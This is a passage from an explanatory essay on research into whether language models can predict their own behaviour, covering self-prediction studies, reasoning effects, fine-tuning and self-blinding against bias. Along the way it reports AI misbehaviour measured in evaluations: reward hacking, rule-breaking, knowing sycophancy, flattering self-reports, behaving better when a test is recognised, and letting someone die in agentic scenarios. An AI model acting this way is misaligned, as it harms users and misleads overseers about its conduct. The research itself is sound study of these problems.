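The +0.53 in the last row shows how much the models have in common. It is calculated from measurements of actual behaviour, so it is not a standard that self-prediction has to meet. If all the models struggle with the same exam subjects, the other models' scores predict each model's scores well, and little that is specific to that model is left for it to predict.

To estimate what is left, Blandfort and Pawar use

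1 − (r/c)²,

where r is the correlation between a model's behaviour and the other models' average, and c is the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach, given the noise in the measurements. With r = 0.6 and c = 0.9, for example, about 56% of the measurable variation would be specific to the model. The estimate was about 4% for exam performance and 10% for reward hacking, but about 97% for breaking the airline's rules.

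A failure to predict is therefore most informative where models differ. But in the airline test, as in the other evaluations with long tasks, the "exact items" included only the opening situation. The model had to forecast a long exchange with a customer or a series of tool calls from that alone, which is hard even for a predictor with good self-knowledge.

DiscrimEval is a cleaner test because about 76% of its measurable variation was specific to the model and the items contained everything that defined a condition. The models' predictions scored +0.26 both when the question was about themselves and when it was about AI agents in general.

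The answers may still reflect a little self-knowledge. After Blandfort and Pawar removed whatever the other models' behaviour could predict, the predictions from exact items still correlated at +0.12 with the model's own behaviour, mostly because of DiscrimEval and Sycophancy. They caution that a model could produce this correlation by reading the items well, without knowing anything about itself.

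The larger models' self-reports were not clearly better than the smaller models'. The estimated improvement was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to +0.17, which is too wide to rule out a real gain.

Results for single evaluations are also noisy, since each correlation uses between 7 and 33 conditions, so the averages are more trustworthy. Blandfort and Pawar excluded nine combinations of model and evaluation because the behaviour never occurred, and six because the measurements were too unreliable. The behaviour may sometimes have been absent because a model recognised a test and behaved better than usual, which the study could not detect. The study fixed its claims in advance and scored them once on fresh data. Three of the thirteen expected outcomes did not occur, including the expectation that self-knowledge would be concentrated in two evaluations.

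### A flattering shift

Models made more favourable predictions about themselves than about AI agents in general. In the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they predicted rates 0.15 lower for themselves, or 0.09 lower when they saw the exact items. For exam performance, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the results and treat it as descriptive.

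A flattering shift can make a prediction more accurate. Without the items, models understated their own reward hacking by only 0.02, while their answers about AI agents in general were 0.31 too high. Across all nine evaluations, though, answers to the general question were less biased, understating the measured rates by 0.07 on average, compared with 0.19 for answers about the model itself.

The wording of the question may explain part of the shift. In a follow-up on the smaller models, 72% of the answers about the model itself were exactly zero, compared with 49% for an otherwise identical question about AI agents in general. A model tends to answer "would you" with a policy, such as "I would not", rather than estimating a frequency as it does for AI agents in general. Even if the stated policy is sincere, it may predict the model's behaviour poorly.

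### When the predictor and the actor are in different conditions

The cautious firm expected to judge the risk of a leak differently if it decided to sue. A language model can likewise predict in one condition and act in another. For example, Blandfort and Pawar collected predictions at temperature 0 but measured behaviour over repeated samples, often with some randomness. They think this mismatch doesn't harm their correlations, since it should affect the overall level of the predictions more than their order.

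Reasoning makes a larger difference. A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers may reach a different decision from the same model answering at once. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested whether a model answering at once can predict the decision it would reach after reasoning. They gave models ethical dilemmas with two options and recorded three pairs of probabilities:

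- p, how often the model chooses each option after reasoning;
- p*, its "gut" answer when it has to choose without reasoning;
- p′, its prediction, made without reasoning, of what it would choose after reasoning.

A model that was unaware of the effect of reasoning would predict its gut answer. Naphade and colleagues therefore checked which of p′ and p* was closer to p, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is

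KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln[p(x)/q(x)].

The divergence is 0 if q equals p, and it grows as q predicts p less accurately. Suppose a model picks option A 90% of the time after reasoning. If it predicts A with probability 0.5 without reasoning, the divergence is about 0.37. If it predicts A with probability 0.8, the divergence is about 0.04.

GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its reasoned choices than its gut answers were. Its immediate answers thus contained some information about how it would decide in a condition it was not in. A cautious agent needs this kind of information to foresee how it would judge if it were reckless.

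Another explanation is that asking for a prediction might just make the model answer more carefully, and so more like a model that has reasoned. In another model, Qwen3-32B, Naphade and colleagues found that the request for a prediction spread attention more widely over the text of the dilemma. They conjecture that this produces a broader analysis, like the one that written reasoning would produce. Testing a request for a careful answer that doesn't mention the model's future choice would help to separate the two explanations.

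On the full set of tasks, which also included predicting a particular word of an answer, models without fine-tuning predicted themselves better on average than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). But the models differed in many ways, so the similarity objection applies here too.

Blandfort and Pawar handle the problem by treating a model with reasoning on and the same model with reasoning off as two different subjects. Turning reasoning on improved predictions from the exact items for two of the three larger models, but it also improved their predictions about AI agents in general. Reasoning also affected whether a model would answer, as when Claude Sonnet 5 answered a question about its record on PropensityBench with reasoning on but refused it with reasoning off.

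### Training that moves the target

Training a model to predict its own behaviour can also change that behaviour, because it changes the weights that produce it. Blandfort and Pawar examined this in four models. They had the models predict their tendency to agree, measured by how much more often a model endorses something when endorsing it means answering "yes" than when it means answering "no". They trained each model on records of how often it had answered yes to various kinds of question. They then measured its behaviour again and compared its new predictions with both its old and its new behaviour.

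| Model | Correlation before training | After training, with its new behaviour | After training, with its old behaviour | Average change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.46 | +0.93 | +0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.76 | +0.95 | +0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +0.76 | +0.85 | +0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | +0.72 | +0.71 | 0.04 |

Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem. The ideal result is a model whose behaviour after training still matches the record it learned from, like a consistent prediction in Death in Damascus. Gemma came close in a single round because its behaviour hardly changed.

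They conclude that a trained model's predictions about itself partly describe how it behaved before training. Their figures support this for Qwen, whose predictions fit its old behaviour better than its new. Llama's behaviour changed the most, and its training data described only the old behaviour, yet its predictions fit the new behaviour much better. Its predictions and behaviour seem to have changed together.

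Guo, Ruis and colleagues report a similar effect in *Introspective Coupling*. They trained models to explain the predictions of similar models, and the explanations often matched the trained model's own current behaviour better than the behaviour of the model it was learning to explain. This happened only if the two models' behaviour stayed similar enough throughout training. So a model trained on an outdated record of its behaviour can still learn to describe its current behaviour, but its description may be outdated if its behaviour moves too far from the record.

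The training also had narrow effects. Blandfort and Pawar used the same kind of training as Binder and colleagues, in which a model learns to predict properties of single answers. Llama's accuracy on new kinds of question rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation for its descriptions of how it tends to behave rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. The other three models had similar results.

This helps reconcile the positive and negative findings, because predicting one answer to a given prompt and knowing how often one does something across many situations appear to be separate abilities. Blandfort and Pawar suggest a reason, which they have not tested. When a model reads a prompt, the network already computes much of its answer, so training only has to teach it to report a property of that answer. But no single computation contains the rate at which the model lies across hundreds of situations,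 so the model would have to learn that rate the way it learns any other fact about the world.

### Asking a copy instead of imagining

A model that is supposed to ignore information it already has may need to know what it would have decided without it. People find this difficult. In studies of hindsight bias, for example, they misjudge what they would have thought before they learned the outcome. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) compares two ways for a model to work out what it would have decided. It can imagine not having the information, or it can send the prompt, with the information removed, to a fresh copy of itself.

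The researchers wrote 65 scenarios that each called for a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or a promotion. Varying the person's gender and race gave 520 prompts. They also wrote a "blind" version of each scenario that left out gender and race and referred to the person as "they". They ran GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on every version, so they knew what each model would have decided without that information.

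They measured each decision by the logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no". The average distances from the blind decision were:

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Decide as you would if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Imagine seeing only the blind version, supplied in the conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

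Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind decision, and asking the models to imagine not knowing moved them furthest. The instructions mostly reduced the differences between demographic groups, but a model can treat all groups alike and still be far from its blind decision, for example if it becomes more likely to say yes to everyone.

These distances can exaggerate the practical effect. A distance of 3.85 means the odds differ by a factor of about 47, but if the odds of "yes" go from 50:1 to 2,350:1, the model answers "yes" either way.

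Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves. The models used it mainly when told to ignore race and gender or to decide as if they didn't know them, and even then in no more than 35% of cases. Their prompts didn't always conceal this information. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender outright, but it used gendered pronouns in 33% of its calls when told to ignore race and gender, and in 18% when told to decide as if it didn't know them.

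To find out what the models would do with a correct result, the researchers themselves supplied properly redacted prompts and the copy's answers. Both models mostly followed the copy. Their decisions were then closer to the blind decisions than when they had no instruction, and they no longer significantly favoured or disfavoured any group.

The method worked less well for sycophancy. In 60 disputes between two people, both models sided more readily with a position when the user held it. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it biased against the user. The models rarely consulted a copy of themselves on their own, so the researchers again gave them the answer from a copy that had not been told which side was the user's. GPT-4.1 followed that answer 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it did not.

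Christian and Mazor take this gap as evidence that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. The gap is suggestive, but GPT-4.1 also overruled the copy in 17% of the cases where the copy had sided with the user, so favouritism can't explain all of its disagreements with the copy.

A copy answers accurately because it is in the condition that the model would otherwise have to imagine. But someone still has to decide what the altered prompt contains, which again raises the problem of choosing the closest state. The models sometimes left the question out of the prompt, as if the copy had already seen the conversation. If the copy samples its answer, it also draws fresh noise, so a single call does not show what that run would have produced. The evidence comes from two fairly old models giving one-word answers. The method also takes extra computation, and it is useful only when the decision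 made in ignorance is the better one.

### A wrong prediction or an ill-defined question

Blandfort and Pawar list the assumptions behind their comparison of what a model predicts it will do with what it does. The prediction and the behaviour must reflect the same disposition and come from the same configuration of the model, and asking for the prediction must not change the behaviour. If any of these assumptions fails, a mismatch need not mean that the model lacks self-knowledge.

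The question about the second character of a response has one correct answer at temperature 0, where the model gives a single response. At higher temperatures each possible character has only a probability, and Binder and colleagues tested predictions of those probabilities separately. A question about what "you" would do is incomplete if the model behaves differently with reasoning on, and after fine-tuning "you" could mean the old model or the new one.

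Predictions are harder to judge when the model is given a description of the situations. For example, how often a model would give up a correct answer under pressure depends on the questions and on how hard the user pushes. A model that imagined different cases from those in the test could predict its behaviour in them correctly and still appear wrong. Blandfort and Pawar checked for this by generating new scenarios from the same descriptions and measuring the models' behaviour in them. If the models had imagined other cases, their predictions should have fitted the new scenarios better than the original test. They did for DiscrimEval, but not for sycophancy, reward hacking or the airline's rules.

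In the evaluations without long tasks, showing the models the exact items removes the ambiguity. Their predictions about themselves were still only moderately accurate, and no better than their predictions about AI agents in general, so these errors come from poor prediction rather than ambiguity. Telling the models how the test worked, without showing the items, did not help.

In tests of agentic misalignment, scenarios with similar descriptions can produce very different behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar gave another model the full text of the original scenarios and had it write new ones. In one of the originals, the tested model can let someone die, and some models did so in up to 85% of runs. In the new versions of that scenario, the models behaved well almost every time. The new versions looked like the originals but rarely recreated the pressure that led to the harmful choice. A model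 asked what it would do "in a situation like this" could therefore answer correctly for one set of scenarios and be badly wrong about the other.
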